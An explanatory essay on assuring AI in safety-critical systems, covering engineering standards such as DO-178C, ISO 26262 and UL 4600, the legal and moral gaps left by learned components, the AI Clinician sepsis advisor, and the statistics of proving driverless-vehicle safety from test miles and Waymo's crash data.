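# Assuring AI in safety-critical systems with control theory, law and social philosophy

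## What assurance is and three gaps that AI opens in it

In safety engineering, assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Engineers need it most for safety-critical systems, whose failure can kill, injure or cause serious damage. *Building Safe Software* (Leveson, 1986) also counts lost property and environmental harm as damage. Safety-critical systems include aircraft controls, car brakes and much hospital equipment.

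With conventional software, engineers gain this confidence by understanding almost completely how the system works, what could go wrong and what prevents it. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) consider that degree of understanding infeasible for a learned component. This is a part of a system, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training data and not from written rules. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the network performs well on its examples. The engineers then hope that it will perform as well on all similar cases, but they cannot justify this in the way they could for a written program.

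A parcel company might replace the driver of a delivery van with an automated driving system. Cameras, radar and laser sensors feed a neural network that identifies pedestrians, vehicles and road signs. Other software uses the network's output to plan a path, and controls the brakes and steering. If the van hits a pedestrian, engineers will want to know whether it behaved as its designers specified, and a court may have to decide who pays. Whether anyone deserves blame is a separate question.

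### Safety, reliability and robustness

Reliability is the probability that a system does its job without failure over a stated time or distance. What counts as a failure depends on what the designers required. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, gives the example of a driver who brakes too late to avoid hitting the car in front. The brakes did not fail, because no designer built them to stop a car in that distance. Safety is the absence of accidents, and it is a property of the whole system in its surroundings, so the van can hit someone even if its brakes work every time.

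A reliable system can therefore be unsafe if its specification is wrong. Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* describes how NASA's Mars Polar Lander, launched in January 1999, was probably lost in this way. The onboard software had to cut the descent engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, on a signal from sensors in the landing legs. Those sensors also gave a brief false signal whenever the legs unfolded. Engineers knew this, but the written software requirements did not mention it, so the software designers did not account for it. Most likely, the legs and software both performed as specified, but the software registered the false signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres up, and the craft struck the surface at 22 metres per second.

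The same kind of error has occurred with people on board. When a plane landed at Warsaw in a thunderstorm in September 1993, its computer-controlled brakes did not work for nine seconds, because the system had not detected the landing. The plane ran off the runway and caught fire. *Reliability requirements*, a section of the textbook *Software Engineering*, recounts that the inquiry found the braking software had worked as specified.

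A system can also be safe but unreliable. A van that pulls over whenever its sensors disagree may hurt nobody, but it will deliver few parcels. Safety and reliability conflict here, and the designers have to choose how much disagreement should make the van pull over.

Robustness is the ability to keep working acceptably when inputs or conditions differ from those planned for. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, adopts definitions under which a reliable system works in given conditions and a robust one works in a variety of circumstances, including uses that nobody anticipated at first. A van that detects pedestrians in dry weather may be reliable in those conditions but still lack robustness if it fails to detect them in snow. Robustness also doesn't correct a bad specification, so a van that follows a dangerous rule equally well in all weather is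 still dangerous.

### From hazards to certification

Engineers begin by looking for hazards, which are circumstances with an unacceptably high risk of leading to harm. For the van, one hazard is a person in its path whom the system has not detected. The engineers try to eliminate each hazard through design or, if they can't, to limit its effects. Then they look for hazards again, because safeguards introduce new ones. From this work they derive requirements for what the system must bring about in the world, such as that the van must stop short of anyone in its path. They then write a specification of how the system will meet the requirements, including, for example, the distance at which the network must detect a person and how hard the van must brake.

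In Bloomfield and Rushby's usage, engineers *validate* the requirements by showing that a system that met them would be safe in its real surroundings. They *verify* the system by showing that the specification fulfils the requirements, the finished product fulfils the specification, and nothing else in the product can do unacceptable harm. Verification can in principle be exact, but validation cannot because it rests on assumptions about the environment. Bloomfield and Rushby count identifying those assumptions among the most fault-prone parts of engineering, and the Mars lander's requirements failed at this step. Other bodies define validation more broadly. In the definition that NIST takes from an international standard, it means confirming with objective evidence that the requirements for a specific intended use have been met.

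Some risk always remains after all the measures to reduce it. This is called residual risk, and somebody has to judge whether it is acceptable. That judgement applies only within the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which a system is meant to work. The van's domain might be one mapped district of a city, at low speed and without snow. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) stress in *Assured Autonomy*, the report of a series of American workshops, that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context, so engineers have to revisit it when the context changes.

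Certification is an authority's formal decision that a system and the evidence for it satisfy the authority's rules. The rules for commercial aircraft require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the entire operating life of all aircraft of the same type.

### The legal terms

An injured person usually claims compensation through tort, the law of civil wrongs. They can do so even if a regulator approved the product, so a certificate does not determine who pays for an accident. The terms below follow English law. Other common-law countries, such as the United States and Australia, largely share its structure.

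A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to injure particular people, though not to guard against every risk. A driver, for example, owes this duty to people on the road. Negligence is the failure to take that care, and a claimant must prove both the failure and the harm it caused. Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm even if no one proves fault.

Product liability covers claims over defective products. These claims can rest on the maker's negligence, but in Britain the Consumer Protection Act 1987 adds a strict form, in which the claimant must show that the product was less safe than people are generally entitled to expect but need not show that the maker was careless.

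Vicarious liability makes one party pay for another's wrong, most often an employer for an employee. If a human driver carelessly runs into a pedestrian while delivering parcels for a company, the driver and the company are both liable, and the pedestrian does not have to prove that the company itself did anything wrong. A claim that the company trained or supervised the driver badly is separate and harder to win.

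### Three gaps with the same causes

Automated systems create problems for engineering, law and ordinary moral judgement at the same time. Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) set out to describe these problems in one vocabulary in *Mind the Gaps*. The six were safety engineers, a hospital clinician, a legal scholar and a philosopher. They described three gaps, in specification, moral responsibility and compensation, and traced all three to the same root causes.

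One cause is the complexity and unpredictability of the environment. City streets hold people and vehicles of many sizes and speeds. They also change as new kinds of vehicle appear, and pedestrians may behave differently once they are used to driverless vans. Another cause is the complexity and unpredictability of the system, with its many sensors and learned components. The last is the transfer of decisions from people to the system. A human driver routinely interprets the law and makes small ethical judgements that nobody has written down. Without a driver, the designers must provide for those judgements in advance.

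The *semantic gap* is the difference between what people intend a system to do and what is written in its specification. The parcel company wants the van to drive safely and considerately, and no list of rules captures all of that for every street. Machine learning lets the designers supply examples instead of rules, so they no longer have to write down what a pedestrian looks like, but they now have to demonstrate that the learned behaviour matches what they meant. Burton and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a network that assigns an 83 per cent probability that an object in one video frame is a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks the same to a human, it assigns 26 per cent to a human being and 67 per cent to a road sign. The designers cannot easily find out why the network's answer changed.

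Developers narrow this gap mostly by requiring less of the system. They can confine the van to streets for which they have detailed maps, which makes the service less useful. They can surround the learned component with other sensors and plausibility checks, which adds parts and cost. They can put a safety driver on board, or have the van stop at the roadside when the situation is ambiguous. Each measure addresses one of the root causes but gives up some of what the company wanted from automation.

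A *responsibility gap* arises when harm occurs but no person had the control or knowledge that moral blame requires. Burton and colleagues use two conditions for blame that go back to Aristotle. The person must have had relevant control over the action, so that it reflected their intentions, and must have understood the action and its likely consequences. Nobody at the parcel company steered the van into the pedestrian. The designers did not intend the collision, and perhaps could not have foreseen that the network would mistake this person for a sign. But ignorance is only a limited excuse, so designers who neglected obvious tests are still to blame for what those tests would have revealed.

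A *liability gap* arises when the victim of a harm cannot get the compensation that would be due if a person had caused it. Vicarious liability requires that somebody has committed a tort, and a driving system cannot commit one because it is not a legal person. So when the company replaces its driver with such a system, the pedestrian loses the claim that was easiest to win. The company may still be liable for its own carelessness in choosing or maintaining the van, but if it followed the manufacturer's guidance, it may not have been careless. In Britain, a 2018 Act requires the insurer of an automated road vehicle to compensate the victim. Burton and colleagues regard this as a patch that does not cover other autonomous systems.

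Their analysis of the law has since found partial support. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics under the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, issued a non-binding statement on liability for AI. SCL, in *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), reports the panel's view that nobody can be vicariously liable for the acts of an AI system as such. The panel nonetheless saw no need for a special liability regime, because negligence and other existing doctrines can generally be applied. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the panel also said a developer is more likely to be liable the more a system does without human input.

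Burton and colleagues had argued that the gap is greatest for the most autonomous systems. This conflicts less with the panel's remark than it seems to, because they were concerned mainly with the company that runs the van, while the panel was discussing the firm that built its driving system. But a pedestrian who sues the developer in negligence has to show what went wrong in design or testing, whereas against a human driver it would have been enough to show careless driving.

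### How one gap widens another

The semantic gap contributes directly to the other two. If the designers could not put their intentions into the specification, the van's behaviour does not fully express those intentions, and the case for blaming them is weaker. The gap also weakens a negligence claim, because the pedestrian must show that the designers ought to have foreseen the risk. Courts also allow manufacturers to take some known risks where a product is useful and as safe as reasonable cost permits. Burton and colleagues expect negligence law to permit the semantic gap because of the benefits of autonomous systems.

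Unresolved legal and moral questions can in turn leave a specification incomplete. Suppose an obstacle blocks the van's lane and the only way past is across a solid centre line. Human drivers often cross it, although the law forbids this, and a van that refuses may surprise the driver behind and cause a rear-end collision. The designers cannot complete the specification until someone decides what the van ought to do, and that decision is partly legal and partly moral. Manufacturers can usually cite compliance with recognised safety standards as evidence of reasonable care, but Burton and colleagues found in 2019 that such standards for autonomous systems had yet to appear. Without them, neither designers nor courts could say with much confidence what reasonable care was.

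Where no statute fills the liability gap, a company that would have to pay for harm caused by a careless employee can avoid paying for harm caused by an equally dangerous machine. This gives the company a financial reason to automate even where automation is more dangerous, and less reason to spend on safety measures. Burton and colleagues propose a statutory form of vicarious liability to remove that incentive. They also propose reflective equilibrium, a procedure of moral deliberation, to help designers decide what a system should do.

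Their argument is conceptual. They worked it through for urban driving and for a system that advises doctors on treating sepsis, but did not measure how often any of the gaps leaves a victim without redress. They called the wider programme of remedies largely aspirational. Their reasoning makes the links between the gaps plausible, but the size of those links is unknown.

Control theory, the mathematics of steering a system by feedback, can help engineers deal with the machine's unpredictability. With a good enough model of the van and its surroundings, they can work out which actions keep the van clear of harm, whatever its neural network proposes. In law, courts and legislators decide who owes care to whom and who pays when that care falls short. Social philosophers examine who can fairly be blamed, how much residual risk some people may impose on others, and who has the standing to decide.

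## How engineering standards work and why learned components do not fit them

Engineers who build conventional safety-critical software follow published standards, which set out the steps to take and the evidence to keep. The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C. An international committee wrote it, and both the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept it as a way to comply with their rules. ISO 26262 is the equivalent for the electronics and software in road vehicles. Both standards set out a chain of steps from hazards to tested code, and several of those steps have no counterpart for a neural network.

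### From a hazard to tested code

The work begins with hazard analysis. ISO 26262 defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour, meaning a failure or any behaviour that departs from the design intent. For the parcel company's van, one such hazard is that the brakes do not respond to a command from the software.

Engineers then assign an integrity level, which determines how rigorous the rest of the work must be. In ISO 26262 the level depends on how bad the injuries could be (severity), how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault could hurt someone (exposure), and how easily the driver or somebody else could still prevent the harm (controllability). The levels run from A to D, the strictest, which applies to a fault that could kill, could matter on almost any journey and leaves the driver no chance to react. DO-178C has five levels in the opposite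 order, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software whose failure has no effect on safety.

Engineers then turn "The van must stop short of anyone in its path" into a requirement on the brake controller, and turn that into lower-level requirements precise enough for a programmer to write code from. They record which lines of code implement each requirement and which requirement each line serves. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes this traceability as part of the foundation of aviation software certification. It also reveals code that serves no requirement and might do something nobody expects.

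Engineers derive tests from the requirements and then measure coverage, the share of the code that the tests exercise. At level C of DO-178C, every statement must run at least once. At level B, every decision in the code must also come out true in at least one test and false in another. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome on its own. Suppose the software should brake if an obstacle is close and the van is moving. One test with both conditions true and one with both false would exercise both outcomes, but would miss the mistake if a programmer had written "or" instead of "and". Tests with only one condition true would reveal it.

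If some code never runs during the tests, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there. If a test fails, engineers follow the records to the faulty lines, correct them and repeat the tests that the change could affect. This process gives engineers good grounds to believe that the software does what its requirements describe and very little else. Estimating the probability of failure requires other evidence.

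### Where a neural network breaks the chain

Hazard analysis carries over to a van with learned components, but parts of the method assume a human driver. Koopman and Widen point out in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that the controllability rating is a problem when nobody is on board. The definition of a hazard is also too narrow, since ISO 26262 covers only malfunctioning behaviour, as Burton and colleagues note. A network may perform as well as it did in training and still miss a pedestrian, without any part having failed. One could call the missed pedestrian a departure from the design intent, but the designers would first have to state that intent precisely.

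Engineers can require a network to detect pedestrians at 50 metres, but nobody can write lower-level rules that pick out every pedestrian and nothing else. Training examples stand in for those rules, and their gaps are hard to see because nobody chose them. In an example from Koopman and Widen, the training data contain too few people in yellow clothing. The network may then fail to recognise a construction worker in yellow who is directing traffic, or may not recognise the worker as a person at all. A reviewer could notice this gap in written requirements but may never think to look for it in a million photographs.

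Traceability also fails, because engineers cannot tell which weights the network uses to detect someone on crutches, or whether some weights produce unwanted behaviour. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, contrasts this with conventional source code, which engineers can trace to functional requirements.

Coverage can still be measured, but it is no evidence that a network has been tested adequately. The code that runs a network is mostly multiplication and addition, and it performs the same operations on every image, with every neuron contributing to some degree to every output. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can therefore achieve 100 per cent coverage. A photograph of an empty road could do this without testing how the network handles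 pedestrians.

Engineers also cannot repair a fault locally. If the van misses people in yellow, there is no faulty line of code to correct. The developers can add photographs of people in yellow and retrain the network, but this may change weights throughout the network, including ones that other detections depend on. They therefore cannot limit the new tests to one changed part. The trained network also has to move from powerful development computers to smaller ones on the vehicle or aircraft, and Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that differences between these computers can introduce subtle discrepancies.

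Some of these difficulties come from the task and would remain without machine learning. A programmer writing a pedestrian detector by hand would also lack a complete definition of a pedestrian. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) separates the problems of working in an unpredictable environment from those of a particular technique, such as a network's sensitivity to small changes in its input. Better networks may reduce this sensitivity but will not provide a complete definition of a pedestrian.

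### The AI Clinician

A lot can go wrong in the specification of even a fairly simple system. Burton and colleagues examined a medical example in detail, the AI Clinician, which is an experimental system that advises doctors on treating sepsis. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection and is associated with at least 1 in 20 deaths in England.

Doctors treat sepsis with antibiotics, and raise low blood pressure with intravenous fluids and drugs called vasopressors. They disagree about the balance between fluids and vasopressors. Large volumes of fluid may increase mortality, while vasopressors are powerful and require close monitoring. The AI Clinician advises only on this balance, and only for patients in intensive care.

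Its designers modelled treatment as a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of a series of decisions in which the best action depends only on the present state. For each four-hour step, the system uses 48 recorded variables to place the patient in one of 750 states, then recommends a dose of fluid and a dose of vasopressor. Each dose can be zero or fall in one of four ranges, which gives 25 combinations. The system learned from past hospital records which combination is most likely to move a patient towards states with higher scores. It generally recommended more vasopressor and less fluid than the patients had received.

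The doctors' intention is to treat and cure the patient. The specification replaces this with moving the patient towards higher-scoring states, and it leaves out much of what doctors consider:

- The model ignores the patient's history, so two patients who reached the same state by different routes get the same advice.
- Patients lose fluid in ways that the electronic record cannot capture. The system may recommend more fluid when a doctor can see that the patient is already waterlogged.
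- Doctors tend to keep treatment steady from one hour to the next, which may be good for the patient. The model has no such inertia unless somebody adds it.

The advice depends only on the current state, so the whole policy would fit in a table of 750 rows. Opacity is not the main difficulty, because engineers could trace and test every row against the specification and still not know whether the advice helps patients.

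Doctors could find that out directly only by following the advice and comparing the results with those of standard treatment. This is ethically difficult because the advice might be dangerous. Doctors can take part in such a trial only if they are unsure which treatment is better, and they may stop being unsure as soon as the system recommends something they consider unwise.

The developers therefore used past records to estimate how patients would have fared under the system's advice. To do this, they had to model the doctors' decisions in the same simplified way, as based on the recorded state alone, and treat all patients in one state as equivalent. That assumption can mislead if, for example, doctors withheld fluid from patients who looked waterlogged and gave it to others in the same recorded state. Fluid might then appear to help only because the patients it would have harmed did not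 get it.

Leaving the final decision to a doctor gives limited protection. The system saves little effort if the doctor works out the treatment independently each time, and it is no longer advisory in practice if a busy doctor accepts the recommendation without checking it.

### What the newer standards change

For cars, ISO 21448 extends the idea of a hazard beyond malfunction to harm caused by an incomplete specification or the limits of the technology, as when low sun blinds a working camera. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour and try to reduce the number of dangerous situations they do not yet know about. In 2019, Burton and colleagues found that work on this approach concentrated on driver assistance. The 2022 edition also covers the driving behaviour of autonomous vehicles.

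UL 4600, from the American safety organisation UL, applies to the whole autonomous vehicle. It was first published in April 2020, and its third edition followed in 2023. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. The harms it covers include damage to property and the environment as well as injury. It strongly recommends adding up the risks of the whole vehicle, whereas carmakers usually judge each hazard separately. It also requires companies to monitor safety indicators after release, in case their earlier assessment was wrong. But the company that writes the safety case has considerable freedom to decide what "safe" means.

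Two further documents deal with the learned component itself. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles, including safety requirements for the component and the quality of its data. It is a "publicly available specification", which ranks below a full international standard. AMLAS, which researchers at the University of York published in 2021, is a voluntary method for building a safety argument about a learned component, from its requirements and data to its deployment. Two Fraunhofer researchers, writing for KAN, a German commission on workplace safety standards, note that AMLAS does not define what "sufficiently safe" means for an AI system.

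In aviation, EASA has developed an approach called learning assurance. Developers must show, with adequate confidence, that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the component meets its requirements on new data and under disturbance. They set quality requirements for the data, record how each version of the network was produced and test it on independent data. They must also estimate how much its performance could fall on inputs it has not seen. After training, they check that the version on the aircraft behaves like the one they tested.

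These measures fill some of the gaps. Developers can now trace requirements to the data and the training process, and they use statistical performance largely in place of code coverage. But they still cannot identify the part of a network that fulfils a particular requirement, and the statistics apply only to conditions that the data represent well.

Regulators have therefore been cautious. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept learned components only below levels A and B, and only if they were trained on labelled examples before deployment. The FAA began with a level D function, a small network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, who can ignore the suggestions. The FAA and the network's developer, Collins Aerospace, agreed on the evidence needed to certify it, and did not relax any requirement on the grounds that the network was only one part of a larger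 system.

EASA is still developing its guidance. EASA (2026) lists a second version from March 2024 and a proposed third version released on 3 June 2026. The proposal adds systems that operate with little or no human intervention. It also adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and which was used to build the AI Clinician.

SAE International and the European standards body EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, ARP6983 / ED-324, which could serve regulators on both sides of the Atlantic. Their committee started from SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a gap analysis of how and why existing standards cannot be reliably used for AI. The first edition will cover only networks that stop learning before use, at level C or below. A first ballot in 2025 produced about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish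 in June 2026, but EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

The FAA's more basic concern is that the draft focuses too much on how developers build a network and too little on the finished product. The agency wants evidence about measurable properties of the trained network, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input. A careful process is good evidence of a good product in conventional software, because people write and review every line. It is weaker evidence for a network, because a well-run training process can still produce one with unexpected weaknesses. But engineers can measure only the properties they think to test, so they have reason to want evidence about both the process and the product.

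### The duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, makes some of these engineering aims legal duties. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings, and the Act suggests means such as backup systems and fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning in use, its developers must reduce the risk that its biased outputs distort later learning.

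The Act does not give a figure for an "appropriate" level. Developers who follow officially recognised European standards are presumed to comply, which sends much of the technical question back to the standards bodies.

An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has also postponed the duties, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026 to systems in listed uses, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

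For cars and aircraft, the Act amends the sector laws so that future rules take its requirements into account, rather than applying the duties directly. EASA proposed detailed specifications for aviation in November 2025. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

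### Can a list of hazards make a vehicle safe?

Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a legal scholar, argue that the more basic problem is how the car standards define safety. ISO 26262 defines it as the absence of unreasonable risk. Manufacturers usually identify hazards, reduce the risk of each, and release the vehicle once no single hazard presents an unreasonable risk. ISO 21448 widens the search for hazards but still relies on engineers being able to find enough of them before release.

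Koopman and Widen doubt this for vehicles on public roads, because the hazards there may have a heavy-tailed distribution, with many kinds that are each very rare. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of hazard and a vehicle meets each of them once in 10 million kilometres. It will meet a hazard every 1,000 kilometres on average. If engineers find and remove 1,000 kinds, the average distance between hazards grows only to about 1,100 kilometres. Each remaining kind is too rare to appear in most test programmes, yet together they make up most of the risk.

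Their other objections concern work that human drivers used to do. A human driver notices when the vehicle is leaving its operational design domain, but an autonomous vehicle has to detect this itself, even when its designers never considered that kind of change. It also has to avoid obstructing others. Emergency services in San Francisco reported at least 55 cases in which robotaxis interfered with their work, and the fire department later put the number at 74. Often a vehicle had stopped because it could not handle a situation safely. Nobody definitively established that any of these incidents harmed a person, but a robotaxi that avoids a collision by blocking a fire engine can still put people in danger.

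Koopman and Widen propose defining acceptable safety as meeting a set of constraints throughout the vehicle's life. One constraint would normally be that risk is sufficiently reduced. Others could limit particular patterns of harm or require vehicles to clear the lane for a fire engine. They would also drop the phrase "in a given environment" from the definition of a safety case, so that a company could not exclude a dangerous situation merely by declaring it outside the vehicle's domain.

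Defenders of the existing standards can reply that the standards already allow for much of this. ISO 21448 accepts repeated improvement as new hazards emerge, and UL 4600 requires monitoring after release. The existing definitions might also cover blocked fire engines. Koopman and Widen anticipate this last reply and answer that companies have a strong incentive to read a standard in whichever way makes compliance cheapest. This is a good reason to state the wider meaning in the standard, though a company could read a vague constraint just as narrowly.

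In aviation, the FAA wants new approaches only where existing methods are clearly insufficient, and the SAE and EUROCAE committee presents its draft as an addition that leaves the established standards unchanged. Both limit the uncertainty by starting with less critical functions. This is reasonable for a network that suggests altitudes to a pilot, but it does little to help the parcel company, because its van has to detect pedestrians with no driver to correct it.

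A list of hazards gives engineers a defined task, but constraints may come from many groups and from future court decisions. Koopman and Widen accept that designers cannot assess every such risk before release, and they present their definitions as a starting point for discussion. They also keep hazard analysis, so the practical disagreement is mainly about how much risk remains in unidentified hazards. Careful analysis before release will find most of the risk if the tail of these hazards is light, but if it is heavy, the manufacturer will discover much of the risk only after the vehicles are on the road.

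## What testing and road experience can prove

If much of the risk lies in hazards that nobody has listed, a manufacturer could measure safety directly by driving the vehicle and counting the crashes. This requires no knowledge of how the vehicle works, so it suits a neural network as well as ordinary code. The difficulty is that the vehicle must be driven a very long way.

### The length of a failure-free test

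Suppose the parcel company's van has the same small chance R of causing a death in every mile it drives. The chance that it covers n miles without causing one is (1 − R)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−Rn) when R is small. The company wants to claim, with confidence C, that the true rate is below R. It therefore needs a test so long that a van with a rate of R or worse would pass with a probability of at most 1 − C. Setting e^(−Rn) equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives the length of the test:

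n = −ln(1 − C) / R

To show with 95 per cent confidence that the van causes deaths at less than a given rate, it must drive about three times the average distance between deaths at that rate without causing any. The factor of three comes from −ln(0.05), which is about 3.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied this to American roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles in 2013. The van would need about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred vehicles driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. A single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

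Passing the test would show only that the van is probably no worse than the average driver. If the van were 20 per cent better, the company would need 11 billion miles for an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating any improvement, and if it were 5 per cent better, the company would need 215 billion. Injuries are far more common than deaths, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so the same test for injuries requires only 3.9 million miles without a reported injury.

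The aviation target is stricter. Demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour requires about 3 billion failure-free hours, or more than 340 years of continuous flight by 1,000 aircraft. Regulators chose such a small number because, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, even at this rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. Each aircraft also has several equally critical systems.

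### Attempts to shorten the test

Engineers have looked for ways around these numbers since long before self-driving cars. In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined the main ones in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and rejected them for the most critical systems.

One proposed way to estimate a very low failure rate was to extrapolate from debugging. Programmers test a program, fix each fault as it appears and record how the failure rate falls. In one experiment, the rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs to less than 0.1 per cent as the programmers removed six faults. Butler and Finelli extended that trend and found that programmers would have to remove 23 faults before the chance of failure in a ten-hour flight fell to one in a billion. Finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years of testing on average, because the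 remaining faults cause failures so rarely.

Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between its 40th failure and its 130th, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Debugging first removes the faults that cause frequent failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

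Another candidate was redundancy, in which three teams write the same program separately and the system follows the majority. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two of the three versions will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are harder than others, and different programmers make mistakes on the same ones. Redundancy still improves reliability, but engineers cannot calculate by how much without measuring the joint failures, which takes as long as the original test. Similarly, two networks that look for pedestrians could both miss a person half hidden by a parked car.

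Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for slow systems that engineers can test much faster than real time. Computers have since made simulated testing far cheaper. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini accepted that this had moved the limits and denied ever having proposed a fixed numerical ceiling. With enough simulated tests, however, the main doubt becomes whether the simulator and the program that checks the answers are correct. For a van, the simulator would have to reproduce pedestrians' behaviour, including behaviour its developers have never seen.

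### Adding what engineers already know

A Bayesian calculation includes what engineers know about a system before the test, which the test-length formula ignores. It starts with a prior, a probability that expresses their existing belief, and updates it with the test results. Littlewood and Strigini first considered an observer with no prior opinion. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer should put the probability of another t hours without failure at t₀/(t₀ + t). The probability is therefore 50 per cent for another period as long as the test, and 9 per cent for another period ten times as long.

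Makers of aircraft software usually know much more than this, because they have traced and reviewed every line. Bloomfield and Rushby explain how conservative Bayesian inference uses that knowledge. The engineers first state how confident they are that the system contains no dangerous faults at all. The calculation then takes the most pessimistic view of the remaining doubt. In a simple version, let p be the prior probability that there are no such faults, and λ the failure rate if there are. The chance of surviving another t hours, after t₀ hours without a failure, is

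[p + (1 − p)e^(−λ(t₀ + t))] / [p + (1 − p)e^(−λt₀)]

Nobody knows λ, so the engineers use the value that gives the lowest chance of survival. If p is 95 per cent, the system has at least a 98.7 per cent chance of running without failure for as long again, and at least a 96 per cent chance of doing so for ten times as long. Bloomfield and Rushby summarise this by saying that n hours without failure make another 10n likely.

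They combine this with a gradual release. An aircraft type may need assurance for a billion flying hours over its life, but perhaps only 100,000 in its first year, when few are flying. Ten thousand hours of testing would support that. The first year's service then supports a larger fleet in the second year, and so on.

Most of the confidence in this calculation comes from the prior. In the example, the engineers began 95 per cent confident that the system was free of faults, and the test left them 96 per cent confident that it would survive the longer period. If they had begun with 10 per cent confidence, the same test would guarantee only about a 16 per cent chance of surviving ten times as long.

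This is a serious problem for learned components, and Bloomfield and Rushby warn that systems containing them may not qualify for the method. No one believes that a pedestrian detector is free of faults, since every such network misses some people. With p close to zero, the guaranteed chance of surviving a long period is also close to zero. Engineers could instead start from a belief that the failure rate is below some small figure, but justifying that belief usually requires an understanding of the design that they lack.

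### Waymo's driverless miles

Autonomous vehicles have now driven some of the distances that seemed out of reach in 2016. Google's test fleet had then covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, too few to compare its injury rate with that of human drivers. Its successor, Waymo, which now runs a commercial robotaxi service, had recorded 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

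Waymo's own researchers carried out the main studies. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023) covered the first 7.14 million driverless miles, and their paper later appeared in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. A larger peer-reviewed study covered about 56 million miles and, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, found 85 per cent fewer suspected serious injuries and 92 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes than with human drivers.

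The figures to June 2026 come from the company's website and use similar methods. Waymo's cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against an estimated 3.77 for human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. This is a reduction of 82 per cent. Crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed also fell by 82 per cent, and crashes with a serious injury or a death by 95 per cent. These counts include crashes that were not Waymo's fault. The reduction varies with the type of crash:

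| Crashes with any reported injury | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

All of these differences are statistically significant. For airbag crashes, the differences in head-on collisions and in secondary crashes are not.

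The data provide much weaker evidence about deaths, which Waymo counts together with serious injuries. Its percentages imply three crashes in the combined category, compared with about 58 for human drivers. If the benchmark is right, the 95 per cent interval for the reduction is about 85 to 99 per cent, which is strong evidence about severe crashes in general. But at the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even if none of Waymo's three crashes was fatal, the test-length formula would give only an upper limit of about 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, and that limit is no lower than the human average.

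This comparison is rough, because the national rate includes motorways, lorries and motorcycles, while Waymo's benchmark covers passenger vehicles on ordinary streets. The large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths plausible, since the same crashes tend to cause both. But a rare kind of failure that almost always kills would not show up in the injury figures.

### Is the comparison fair?

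The most obvious objection is that crashes involving human drivers are under-reported. Waymo must report any contact that causes damage or injury, while most human crash data come from the police, who never hear of many crashes. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, estimates that drivers do not report 60 per cent of crashes with only property damage and 32 per cent of those with injuries. A simple comparison would therefore make Waymo look worse than it is, so the company concentrates on crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag, and raises the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes.

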